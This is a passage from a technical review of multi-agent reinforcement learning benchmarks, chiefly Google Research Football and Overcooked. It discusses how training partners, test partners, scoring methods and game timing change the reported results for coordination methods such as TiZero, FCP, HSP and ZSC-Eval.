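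Fictitious Cross-Play trains a main team and a separate group of challengers. The main team plays against itself, its earlier versions and the challengers. The challengers train against saved versions of the main team to find its weaknesses. Since the saved versions don't change, each challenger only has to learn to cooperate. "Cross-play" here refers to playing against opponents from a separate group, but teammates still train together.

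In full 11-a-side matches, the resulting team won more than 94% of the time against both the hard built-in AI and TiKick, with an average goal difference above 2.7. The result against TiKick is more informative, because TiKick is a learned team that usually beats the built-in AI.

#### TiZero

Lin and colleagues also used a growing collection of opponents to train TiZero, which controls ten players in full matches. Training began with ten levels of difficulty. In the first, the players and the ball started close to the opponents' goal, so even an untrained team had a good chance of scoring. In later levels, they started further away and the opponents were faster and fitter. The opponent in each level was a copy of TiZero from the level before.

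After the last level, training alternated between two stages. In the first, TiZero played its most recent saved version in 80% of matches and older versions in the rest, until it won 80% of its matches against the most recent one. In the second, it played against the whole collection and faced difficult opponents more often. If *p* is TiZero's chance of beating an opponent, the chance of facing that opponent is proportional to (1 − p)². An opponent that TiZero beats half the time therefore comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. Once TiZero won 80% of its matches on average, a copy of it joined the collection.

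Training took 45 days on 800 processors and two graphics chips. The first ten levels brought TiZero almost up to the standard of the hard built-in AI, and playing against the collection raised it well above that standard. The next table compares TiZero with TiKick, WeKick, the hard built-in AI, and the team that came third in a 2022 competition. The last column shows assists divided by goals.

| Team | Matches won | Passes | Goals | Assists | Assists per goal |
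|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiZero | 85.0% | 19.2 | 3.42 | 1.30 | 0.38 |
| TiKick | 54.3% | 7.0 | 1.79 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Third place, 2022 | 43.0% | 4.0 | 1.43 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| WeKick | 26.8% | 5.3 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Hard built-in AI | 15.6% | 11.5 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

These win rates appear to come from matches against a mixed pool of opponents, since TiKick wins about 94% of its matches against the built-in AI alone. The pool included the saved versions of TiZero. TiZero had trained until it could beat its earlier versions, so its 85% win rate partly measures how well the training achieved its goal.

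Lin and colleagues take TiZero's passes and assists as evidence that it cooperates more than the other teams. TiZero passes the most, but the built-in AI comes second in passing and last in wins, so the number of passes is a poor guide to a team's quality. TiZero has more assists mainly because it scores more goals, and it has no more assists per goal than the built-in AI.

TiZero's reward encouraged some of this behaviour. Its players earned 0.05 for a successful pass before a goal and a tiny amount for every step in possession, and lost 0.001 for crowding together. The researchers did not test how much TiZero would pass without these rewards.

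TiZero also learned to set an offside trap. It trained mainly against copies of itself, which suggests that the trap is useful against more than the built-in opponent. The researchers illustrate the trap with screenshots from a match, but these don't show how often it works or against which opponents.

#### The JiDi ranking

A public ranking tests a team against opponents that its developers did not choose. The JiDi platform lets people submit football teams, plays matches between them and continually updates their rankings. By 2023 it had run 23,562 matches among 486 teams in 11-a-side (about 97 per team) and 24,520 among 372 teams in five-a-side. TiZero ranked first in 11-a-side in October 2022, with a win rate of 95.8%.

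This is the best available evidence that TiZero plays well against unfamiliar opponents. However, the percentage depends on the other entrants, and would be easier to achieve if many of them were weak. Entrants also supply complete teams, so the ranking does not test how well a player cooperates with teammates it has not trained with.

### Recent results and differing settings

Much of the football research from 2025 and 2026 is about learning faster in small tasks. *MARPO* (2025) describes a method that outperformed MAPPO early in training in several scenarios but was only competitive with it over training as a whole. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 3 versus 1 and a drill with four attackers and two defenders, and *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses 3 versus 1 and "run,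 pass and shoot".

In 3 versus 1, the policy-based methods in the 2023 benchmark already won about 90% of the time. A new method can still learn the drill sooner, but it can't win much more often. The corner drill and the 11-a-side match left more room for improvement in that benchmark, although Fictitious Cross-Play had already achieved a much higher win rate in 11-a-side.

Small differences in a drill may also be due to chance. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates each win rate from 80 episodes, 16 for each of five training runs. If the true rate is 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way, and two methods would need to differ by about 12 points to be clearly distinguishable. Differences between training runs make the real uncertainty larger. In the 2023 benchmark, a 12-point threshold would separate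 the best policy-based method from the worst in the corner drill, but not in 3 versus 1.

The rules also vary between studies. The episodic-memory study rewards only goals, whereas *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also uses checkpoints. It modifies the drill in which five defenders chase a lone attacker by moving two of them in front of the attacker and halving the maximum length to 200 steps. *SLICR* (2026) uses the same shorter limit and adds a version with four defenders in front. It also trains six-player teams against the built-in AI to obtain a set of different strategies. This variety makes the task less dependent on one script, but the results are not comparable with those from the original drill.

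These studies show that researchers were still using the simulator in late 2026, but not that its developers still maintain it, since anyone can copy and modify open-source code. The episodic-memory study, for example, uses a version of the football environment from a 2021 research project.

*R2D-RL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is one newer alternative, which adapts the RoboCup 2D football simulator for MARL. It has full 11-a-side matches in which each player acts on its own noisy, local view of the pitch. It also has its own script, based on a team that has won the RoboCup competition several times. In one of its two action sets, choosing an action such as a pass runs that team's hand-written routine, and the script takes all free kicks and corners. A win in R2D-RL would therefore also raise the question of how much of the play the agents had learned.

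## How the choice of test partners and scores changes the results

An Overcooked agent that works well with one partner may fail with another, and a Google Research Football team that beats one scripted opponent may lose to a different opponent. The ranking of training methods therefore depends on which partners and opponents researchers use and how they combine the scores.

### Kinds of test partner

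*ZSC-Eval* compares the partners that researchers have used in Overcooked. The table below follows its assessment, with some added detail.

| Partner | Cost | Variety | Likeness to real partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | High, and hard to repeat exactly | Wide | Full, if the agent is meant for people |
| Human proxies | Medium, since they need recordings | Narrow | Partial, since they don't adapt |
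| Agents from separate training runs | Low | Narrow | Low |
| Scripted specialists | High, since someone has to write each one | As wide as the set of scripts | Good for the habits in the scripts |
| Random agents | Low | Narrow | Low, except for complete beginners |

Separately trained test partners can also behave much like the partners an agent trained with. Many methods train an agent with a group of self-play partners, and *ZSC-Eval* found that such groups learned similar behaviour even when they differed in their random starting points, settings and network designs. If researchers instead pair the finished agents from different methods, some agents may meet partners they trained with. Leaving those partners out means that the methods are no longer all tested with the same partners.

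### Partners with different levels of skill

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced fictitious co-play (FCP) to prepare agents for human partners without recording any human games. It works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, so that they can settle on different conventions.
2. Keep three versions of each: the untrained agent, the finished agent, and one from the middle of training that earned about half the final reward. This gives 96 partners.
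3. Freeze these partners so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the group.

The new agent has to adapt to its partners because they are fixed. To find out which kind of variety mattered, the researchers trained another agent with only the 32 fully trained partners. The table shows the average number of soups per 540-step episode across the five original kitchens.

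| Test partner | All three skill levels | Finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Variety in skill mattered more than the number of partners. With only 12 training partners, taken at three skill levels from each of four self-play runs, the FCP agent averaged 8.4 soups with the human proxy. Increasing the number of runs from 32 to 128 made almost no difference. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that the test with untrained agents favours FCP, because it had trained with similar agents.

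Next, 114 people each played 20 one-minute episodes with a mixture of agents. After every two episodes, participants said which of the two partners they preferred and how strongly. Teams with the FCP agent delivered significantly more soups on average than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a group of 32 that had trained together, or a human-aware agent trained with a human proxy (p < .001 for each). People also preferred the FCP agent to all three, though the preference over the human-aware agent only just reached significance (p = .047).

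People clearly preferred the human-aware agent to the group-trained agent (p = .003), even though teams with either agent delivered similar numbers of soups.

The study shows that varied artificial partners can prepare an agent better than a rough model of human play can, but it does not show that human data is useless. Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded games per kitchen and trained the practice partner on half of this data. Carroll and colleagues had more than twice as many games to split in the same way. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with human data.

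They also warn that more complex games might need an unrealistically large group of partners. Kang and colleagues later tested FCP in a task where four agents must each reach a different goal, with 24 possible ways to divide the goals. FCP agents averaged 987 points with copies of themselves and 236 with agents from other training runs. Kang and colleagues' own method averaged 982 and 957. FCP agents also scored poorly with unfamiliar partners in OvercookedV2.

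### Partners with private tastes

All of FCP's partners learn from the same reward for delivering soup. A person might also dislike fetching dishes, or prefer tomatoes to onions. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* introduced hidden-utility self-play (HSP), which trains agents with partners that have preferences like these.

In the first stage, a partner and a helper train together with different rewards. The helper receives the usual reward, while the partner receives a private one:

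R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₘφₘ

Each φ records whether an event has happened, such as picking up a tomato, and each weight *w* sets how much the partner likes or dislikes it. The researchers draw many sets of weights at random, train a pair of agents for each, and keep the partners whose games differ most in how often each event occurs. They then train a new agent on the usual reward with 36 partners, half chosen this way and half from MEP, which rewards variety among partners.

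The paper proves that for any fixed way of playing, there is a private reward that accounts for it. The proof doesn't cover people who adapt to the agent, and a short list of events cannot represent every possible reward.

The researchers added two kitchens in which players' preferences matter. In Distant Tomato, a team can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is the better choice. All of FCP's training partners learned to make only onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the FCP agent added onions and made a worthless mixture. Many Orders has three pots and also allows both ingredients, which gives a pair more ways to divide the work.

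The table compares HSP with FCP, MEP and TrajeDi, which encourages its practice partners to play in different ways. The proxy scores are for one of the two starting positions.

| Kitchen and test partner | FCP | MEP | TrajeDi | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring, human proxy | 161 | 162 | 151 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit, human proxy | 96 | 109 | 60 | 107 |
| Distant Tomato, script that only adds tomatoes | 16 | 20 | 23 | 278 |
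| Distant Tomato, people who preferred onions | 344 | 325 | 335 | 340 |
| Many Orders, people | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

In Distant Tomato, HSP scored nearly 12 times as much as the next best method when paired with the tomato script, but about the same as the other methods when paired with people who preferred onions. Testing with the script reveals a serious failure in the other methods that testing with the human proxies could not, because the proxies can only make onion soup. But it doesn't show how often an agent would meet a partner like the script.

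The 60 human participants, divided among five kitchens, first played freely and ranked the agents by how much they helped, with HSP the clear favourite. They then tried to score as many points as possible. In the three older kitchens, HSP scored significantly more only in Counter Circuit. People who want a high score may go along with an agent's habits, so free play is a better test of whether the agent adapts to their habits.

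Details of training can matter more than the choice of method. With human proxies in Coordination Ring, the best previously published scores were 93 from one starting position and 107 from the other. The researchers testing HSP trained their own versions of FCP and MEP, which scored over 160. HSP did not improve on these versions, but it would have looked like a large improvement over the published scores.

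### Selecting partners and scoring agents

*ZSC-Eval* uses private tastes to create partners for testing. Each partner's reward is

r_w = r + w₁φ₁ + … + wₘφₘ

where *r* is the usual reward. At most three weights differ from 0, and all lie between −20 and 20. A weight of −20 for delivering soup, for example, produces a partner that leaves deliveries to the other cook. The toolkit then takes these steps:

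1. Train up to 194 partners, each alongside an agent that receives the usual reward. This second agent serves as an approximate best response to the partner.
2. Discard partners that cannot complete a delivery even with their best response.
3. Select partners whose best responses differ as much as possible.
4. Add an earlier, less skilled version of each selected partner, for a total of 20 or 30 in Overcooked.

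The toolkit compares the best responses to partners because partners that behave differently can require the same response. If one partner stands in a corner and another walks in circles out of the way, the agent has to cook alone in both cases.

To measure the differences, the toolkit counts how often each event occurs when a best response plays with its partner. These counts form a list θᵢ. It multiplies the lists in pairs to fill a table K, with Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ, and calculates

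BR-Div = det(K)

where det is the determinant. Suppose there are two kinds of event. Two best responses with lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a BR-Div of 1. If the second list is (0.8, 0.6), BR-Div falls to 0.36, and if the lists are identical it is 0. The toolkit samples many sets of partners and keeps the one with the highest value.

It then scores an agent π by comparing it with the best response to each partner πᵢ:

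BR-Prox(π) = IQM of J(π, πᵢ) / J(BRᵢ, πᵢ)

J is the average return of a pair. IQM, the interquartile mean, is the average of the results without the lowest and highest quarters. In this made-up example, two agents each play with the same four partners.

| Partner | Best response | Agent A | A's share | Agent B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 120 | 0.60 |
| Competent | 160 | 120 | 0.75 | 120 | 0.75 |
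| Slow | 80 | 20 | 0.25 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Beginner | 40 | 0 | 0.00 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Overall | | mean 85 | BR-Prox 0.50 | mean 85 | BR-Prox 0.75 |

Both agents average 85 points, but B has the higher relative score because it comes much closer to the best response with the two weaker partners. Mean returns give more weight to skilled partners, because there are more points to win or lose with them.

The relative score has weaknesses too. The interquartile mean leaves out A's complete failure with the beginner, the kind of rare failure that Knott and colleagues designed their unit tests to catch. The score also depends on how well the best responses are trained, since a poorly trained one raises every agent's score.

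### Results in Overcooked

*ZSC-Eval* tested seven methods in nine kitchens, using three group sizes for the methods that train with a group. HSP came first in 13 of the 27 comparisons and MEP in eight. Self-play came last in 22.

HSP had an advantage because it trains with partners made in much the same way as the test partners. As a check, a human study had 145 valid participants play in two kitchens with seven agents each. The paper compares how five methods ranked in this study with how they ranked with other kinds of partner.

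| Kitchen and test partner | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring, people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| Coordination Ring, *ZSC-Eval* partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring, human proxies | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring, self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit, people | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
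| Counter Circuit, *ZSC-Eval* partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit, human proxies | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Counter Circuit, self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

Agreement with the human ranking is measured by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The *ZSC-Eval* partners matched the human ranking at least as well as any alternative, but did better than human proxies in only one kitchen. Self-play ranked last with every kind of partner, which raises all the correlations. When self-play is left out of the ranking, agreement in Counter Circuit falls to 0.2 with human proxies as partners and −0.8 with self-play agents as partners.

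All the methods also had lower relative scores with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. Larger training groups helped less with experts. The researchers suggest that these groups contain too few different kinds of expert.

Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages hardly separated the methods, and even self-play did well there. *ZSC-Eval* therefore recommends making test kitchens more complex in two ways:

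- **More interaction between the cooks.** In Bothway Coordination, for example, a counter separates the cooks and both sides have onions and pots, so ingredients can pass in either direction. In Blocked Corridor, a passage one square wide joins the two halves of the kitchen.
- **A more complex task.** Some new versions of the old kitchens allow up to five kinds of soup. Larger training groups brought a clear improvement only in kitchens with several recipes, so the researchers advise making the task more complex first.

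A kitchen may separate the methods more clearly because its recipe is harder to cook, even if it is no better at testing cooperation. Researchers should therefore check how well each agent does with a familiar partner.

### Unfamiliar teammates in football

*ZSC-Eval* also tested the seven methods in the football drill with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper. The six test partners have different preferences for passing, receiving and shooting. Each trained agent played ten episodes with each of 168 combinations of partners. Some of these teams may include copies of the tested agent, because the toolkit's definition uses copies to fill any empty places.

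The Overcooked column below gives each method's average rank over the 27 comparisons, calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Average rank in Overcooked | BR-Prox in football (95% interval) | Goals per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 2.0 | 0.80 (0.72–0.88) | 0.40 |
| MEP | 2.4 | 0.78 (0.71–0.85) | 0.38 |
| FCP | 3.9 | 0.78 (0.72–0.85) | 0.38 |
| TrajeDi | 3.9 | 0.81 (0.75–0.89) | 0.40 |
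| COLE | 4.6 | 0.75 (0.69–0.84) | 0.36 |
| E3T | 4.6 | 0.66 (0.59–0.74) | 0.31 |
| Self-play | 6.5 | 0.20 (0.14–0.24) | 0.09 |

Self-play is far behind at the bottom of the rankings in both games, which partly supports the paper's description of the rankings as similar. But the intervals for the top five methods in football overlap so much that their order means little. The results support training with varied partners in both games, but they don't show which way of creating that variety is best.

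These results also show why a relative score is useful. Dividing the goals by BR-Prox suggests that even the best responses scored only about half the time with these partners, while teams that train together score in about nine out of ten attempts at this drill. Much of the drop to 0.40 goals therefore comes from the partners' own habits and limited skill.

### Whose idea of variety?

The designers' list of events limits how varied the test partners can be. *ZSC-Eval* acknowledges that designers must choose these events by hand and cannot list them all, and that the events may not fully represent real partners.

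Under the published weights for Overcooked, partners can like or dislike fetching onions and filling pots, and they can dislike delivering soup. But the weights for moving and for using counters are always 0, so no partner is rewarded for going clockwise or for passing onions across a counter. Partners can still develop such habits as a way of satisfying other preferences. The toolkit also takes counter use into account when it selects partners, and the selected partners use counters more.

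The list also limits how many partners the toolkit can treat as different. With *m* kinds of event on the list, BR-Div is 0 for any set of more than *m* partners, however differently they play. The partners are also frozen, so unlike people, they don't learn to work around an agent's habits during a game.

This objection applies to other artificial partners too, since someone has to write the scripts or decide which training runs to use. An explicit list of events at least lets other researchers see the choices and change them. The agreement with the human study is better evidence for the toolkit than the variety of its partners is, but it comes from only two kitchens. A stronger test would use events chosen by one team to predict how well agents cooperate with people in kitchens designed by another.

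Researchers still use this approach. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* tests each agent in Overcooked with 12 such partners, selected from 60 candidates in each kitchen. The agent and its partner also swap places, because the two cooks may see different things.

### Human studies that disagree

Rankings can also differ between studies with human partners. In Counter Circuit, participants in *ZSC-Eval* scored highest with HSP, followed by FCP, MEP and COLE. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, the order in the same kitchen was COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, which gives a rank correlation of −0.8 between the two studies.

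In a study by Li and colleagues, who created COLE, 130 participants generally preferred it to the alternatives when judging how well they understood an agent's intentions, how much it contributed and how well the team worked together. Rivalry between research teams is unlikely to explain COLE's low rank in *ZSC-Eval*, because the two papers share several authors. However, *ZSC-Eval* replaced one of COLE's calculations with a simpler one to save time. It also left out the part of E3T that predicts a partner's moves, which may help explain why E3T ranked below FCP in *ZSC-Eval* but above it in Jha and colleagues' human study.

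The same method can also produce better or worse agents in different training runs. In a study with 40 people, *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) accounted for this by choosing at random from five training runs of each method. This makes the results depend less on one lucky run.

The most recent large comparison confirms the value of varied partners, but FCP and MEP no longer lead. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, the agent trained with varied partners in many kitchens scored highest with people and, on average, in cross-play and with human proxies. Participants rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating, and said it got in their way the least.

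The agent's internal state gives a clue to why it did well. The researchers could estimate from it how far a partner had progressed in training, and the estimates improved as an episode went on. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was skilled. With a less skilled partner, it usually went to the other pot, where its onion would complete a soup.

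Studies also differ widely in how long people play with each agent. In that study, people played 200 steps with each agent in a kitchen. In *CooT*, 36 people played eight 200-step episodes with each agent, so that the agent could learn from earlier episodes. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used single games of 2,400 steps, partly to measure how well teams adapt during a game. An agent that starts badly but learns quickly could rank much higher in a long test than in a short one.

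Team size can also matter. *Beyond Partner Diversity* tested agents with one person and with two people at once. With two people, an agent may also have to deal with habits the pair develops together.

### What people want from a partner

People may want more from a partner than a high score. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) studied whether people like to control what their partner does. During training, they varied the agents' rewards for putting onions in pots, filling dishes and delivering soup. Each agent could observe its current reward settings, so a person could later change its behaviour by changing those settings.

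In the first experiment, 59 people played with both an adjustable agent, whose settings were hidden and neutral, and a self-play agent. Teams with the adjustable agent scored significantly more in every original kitchen except Forced Coordination, and most people preferred that agent in the same four kitchens. In Forced Coordination, all three rewarded jobs belong to the cook on one side, so changing the rewards did little to vary how the pair worked together. The results can therefore depend heavily on which events the designer chooses to reward.

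In the second experiment, 116 people played in two kitchens each. In each kitchen, they had three rounds with each of three versions of the agent:

- a controllable version, which they could encourage or discourage from delivering soup and from adding onions;
- a fixed version, whose settings they could see but not change;
- a hidden version, whose settings they could not see.

They then chose one version for a final round, and most chose the controllable one.

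After each round, participants rated their partner on a 21-step scale. Holding the score constant, McDonald and Gonzalez found that people rated the controllable version 1.39 steps more enjoyable than the hidden one, a slightly larger effect than the 1.23 steps added by an extra soup. Seeing the settings without being able to change them made a partner seem more predictable, but not significantly more enjoyable or effective. People gave lower ratings when an agent didn't seem to follow its settings, especially if they had chosen the settings themselves.

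In three of the five kitchens, participants tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that participants gave up some points to have a more predictable partner. But participants had tried the controls in only three rounds per kitchen, so they may not have known which settings scored best.

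## Changes to Overcooked's timing, communication and control

"Overcooked" now refers to a family of games whose scores are not comparable, partly because cooking times and episode lengths differ. Researchers have also changed whether the game waits for slow players, whether the cooks can talk, and whether one program controls both cooks. Each change affects which failures of teamwork a test can reveal.

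### How many soups one pot can make

*VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a short version of Overcooked as one of ten games for testing vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. Episodes last 50 steps, and a soup cooks in 5 steps. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original cooking time of 20 steps but stops the game after 100 steps.

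The table compares these versions with the original and with CoGrid's re-implementation. The ceiling is the episode length divided by the cooking time, rounded down. The next column adds 11 steps to the cooking time of each soup, because trained pairs needed that long to empty and refill the pot in the original Cramped Room.

| Version | Steps per episode | Cooking time | Ceiling for one pot | With 11 extra steps per soup | Published score |
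|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 20 | 20 soups | about 13 | 20 points per soup |
| CoGrid | 1,000 | 30 | 33 soups | about 24 | 20 points per soup |
| Symmetric kitchen, Mu and colleagues | up to 100 | 20 | 5 soups | about 3 | Steps taken to finish |
| VS-Bench, Xu and colleagues | 50 | 5 | 10 soups | about 3 | 0 for random play, 100 for a reference agent |

A score of 260 means 13 soups in both versions, but it is 65% of the maximum in the original and 39% in CoGrid's version. Losing ten steps to a collision uses up 2.5% of an episode in the original and 20% of one in VS-Bench. A bad start therefore does much more damage in a short episode. Short episodes also give an agent little time to learn its partner's habits and cannot show whether the pair would get stuck later.

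In these four versions, both cooks act at every step, and a step is one move or one interaction. Other versions define a step differently. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also uses episodes of 50 steps, but the cooks choose operations such as picking up or cutting an ingredient, and there are 30 recipes. *DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) uses episodes of 4,000 steps, each a single tick of the simulator, and only four orders arrive in that time.

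Small changes to the rules can add failures that have little to do with teamwork. In VS-Bench, players must start the pot themselves, and Xu and colleagues show a game in which a model started it after the second onion, so the soup earned nothing. The best model scored 17.1 on their scale, while people averaged 87.9. One open model was the most accurate at recognising what was in the kitchen images (72.9%) but still scored slightly below random play, so recognition errors cannot fully explain the low scores. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the gap between models and people may be much smaller now.

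### Fast agents and slow agents

When players can act at any time, an agent can raise the team's score by deciding faster than a person and taking more actions. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) has both players move at the same time, to make the score depend on strategy instead.

One of Paleja and colleagues' kitchens gives more points for soups with mixed ingredients, which the cooks can make by passing ingredients across a central counter. Two scripted cooks scored 306 when they worked separately and 408 when they shared ingredients. Agents trained by fictitious co-play scored about the same as the separate cooks, and teams of a person and one of these agents did not score much higher. In a study with 50 people, none of the researchers' own kinds of agent matched the score of the scripted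 pair that shared ingredients.

Speed could not raise these scores, so they are fairly good evidence that the teams had missed a better joint plan. But the scripted cooks were built to work together, while the people had to find a plan with an unfamiliar partner. With simultaneous moves, an agent also loses nothing by taking too long to decide, a failure that would matter in a real kitchen.

Language models have often been too slow for the real-time game. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, worked with a version that runs at about three moves a second, in which orders expire and overcooked food can catch fire. Their agent divides the work between two language models and a script:

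1. A message from the human player goes to both models at once.
2. The fast model, a compressed version of Llama 2, starts choosing jobs such as "chop lettuce" from the raw message.
3. The slow model, GPT-3.5, works out what the person meant and passes this on. The fast model then uses this interpretation in place of the raw message.
4. The script turns each job into single moves.

The slow model also writes replies and checks whether the agent has done what the person asked. Sixty volunteers, 15 for each kitchen, played with this agent and with two versions that each lacked one of the models.

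| Agent | Time to choose a job | Time to choose a move | Ring | Bottleneck | Partition | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models and the script | 1.07 s | 0.08 s | 114 | 130 | 100 | 117 |
| Fast model and the script | 2.30 s | 0.28 s | 93 | 104 | 58 | 71 |
| Slow model and the script | 4.16 s | 0.61 s | 81 | 102 | 33 | 61 |

At three moves a second, a delay of 4.16 seconds lasts about 12 moves. The slow model's team did worst in Partition, where a wall separates the players and neither can finish an order alone. A person there has to wait for a slow partner, but in the other kitchens they can work on something else.

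Speed explains only part of the difference. The agent with both models also weighs each job by a hand-written estimate of its value, which the version with only the slow model could not do. The hand-written script matters even more. When Liu and colleagues removed it and let the fast model choose single moves, the agent kept getting stuck and missed every order. Much of the agent's basic skill therefore came from the script, as with football teams that use the "built-in" action.

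Jiao and colleagues handle slow models differently, by pausing the game while the model computes its next action. A model that takes a minute for each decision then scores the same as one that makes the same decisions in a tenth of a second. This makes planning errors easier to see, but the score no longer reflects whether a person would find the agent too slow to play with.

### Cooks that can talk

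In the game that Liu and colleagues built, people can give the agent requests by speaking or by pausing the game to type, so it is possible to test whether an agent understands them. The researchers wrote ten commands of each of three kinds and gave the agent five attempts at each command. It passed a command if it succeeded within 60 seconds on at least three attempts.

| Kind of command | Example | Both models | Fast model only | Slow model only |
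|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quantity | "Chop 3 Lettuce" | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Hint | The soup order is about to expire | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ambiguous | "Chop 1 more" | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

On ambiguous commands, the slow model alone did as well as the slow and fast models together, though it took longer. Another test showed a failure that Overcooked without communication could not reveal. The fast model alone kept making a soup that the person had requested once, long after the last order for it.

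But chat makes part of the original problem easier, because an agent told to "chop 3 tomatoes" doesn't have to infer its partner's plan from the partner's movements. A good score may also be largely due to a person giving clear orders.

Collab-Overcooked, a 2025 version, requires communication. According to the comparison of cooking games by Jiao and colleagues, each cook has its own language model, only one cook knows the recipe, and every task requires the cooks to pass things to each other. A cook can use a special action to ask the other to do a job. The game therefore shows when a cook fails to ask, explain or comply. Language models already share a language, so they mostly avoid the misread signals that cause problems between unfamiliar partners in OvercookedV2.

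### Identical models without messages

Yuan and colleagues kept the recipes and operations of Collab-Overcooked but removed the request action. They also let both cooks reach every station and told both the recipe. Comparing scores from the two versions would not show how much messages help, because the other changes also remove the need to share knowledge and pass items.

Symmetry remains a problem. Both cooks run the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with the same instructions except for one line that calls one the Chef and the other the Assistant. Only one cook can use a station at a time. Two copies of a model that observe the same kitchen and reason in the same way will tend to choose the same station, clash, and then both switch to the same alternative.

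Randomness helps only a little. Suppose two agents have to choose different targets out of *K*, and both choose target *k* with probability pₖ. The chance that they clash is

p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K² ≥ 1/K

With eight targets, the two agents therefore choose different ones at most 7/8 of the time. To collect all eight in four steps, they have to choose different targets every time, with eight, six, four and then two remaining. The chance of this is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. Football players who share a network can face the same difficulty.

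One common remedy is to give agents a theory of mind, meaning that each predicts what the other will do and responds to the prediction. Yuan and colleagues argue that an agent learns nothing new by predicting a copy of itself. In their alternative, theory of scene, the model first assesses whether the roles already divide the work and whether each target needs both agents, only one, or several stages in turn. It then works out a division of labour for the whole team and takes the part that fits its role.

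The first test was a game with eight balls and a limit of ten steps. A light ball needs exactly one agent and a heavy ball needs both. Pairs using theory of scene collected all the light balls in 99.3% of episodes and all the heavy ones in 100%. The rates were 72.7% for light balls and 86.7% for heavy ones when the agents predicted each other, and 40.7% and 96.7% when they simply reasoned about the scene and acted, a method called ReAct.

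The role names were essential. When the researchers gave both agents the same description and turned off the randomness in the model's output, success with the light balls fell to 0.7%. The agents break the symmetry because someone labelled them in advance, and two strangers may not have such labels.

The next table gives the average number of dishes per episode in Overcooked, over 15 episodes at each level of difficulty. ProAgent and HypMinds are more elaborate methods of predicting a partner.

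| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 4.93 | 3.47 | 2.13 | 2.27 | 0.60 | 1.07 | 2.41 |
| Basic theory of mind | 5.53 | 4.47 | 2.73 | 3.27 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 3.09 |
| ProAgent | 6.00 | 3.73 | 2.87 | 3.80 | 1.27 | 0.80 | 3.08 |
| HypMinds | 4.67 | 5.00 | 3.07 | 3.27 | 1.47 | 1.33 | 3.13 |
| Theory of scene | 6.47 | 5.73 | 3.40 | 3.53 | 1.67 | 1.20 | 3.67 |

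Theory of scene has the highest average and leads at four of the six levels, but this does not show that predicting a partner is a mistake. When Yuan and colleagues added their two questions to the basic theory-of-mind method, its throughput rose to an average of 1.66 times ReAct's across the levels, compared with 1.67 for theory of scene. Most of the benefit in Overcooked seems to come from thinking about the task and the roles, whether or not the agent also predicts its partner. In the game with the balls, the same addition reduced pairs' success at lifting the heavy ones from 86.7% to 68.7%.

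### Reasoning to different depths

Mu and colleagues offer another explanation for why prediction sometimes fails. They define how deeply an agent reasons about its partner:

- An agent of depth 0 treats its partner as part of the kitchen and does whatever looks best.
- An agent of depth 1 assumes that its partner has depth 0, predicts its action and responds.
- An agent of depth 2 assumes that its partner has depth 1.

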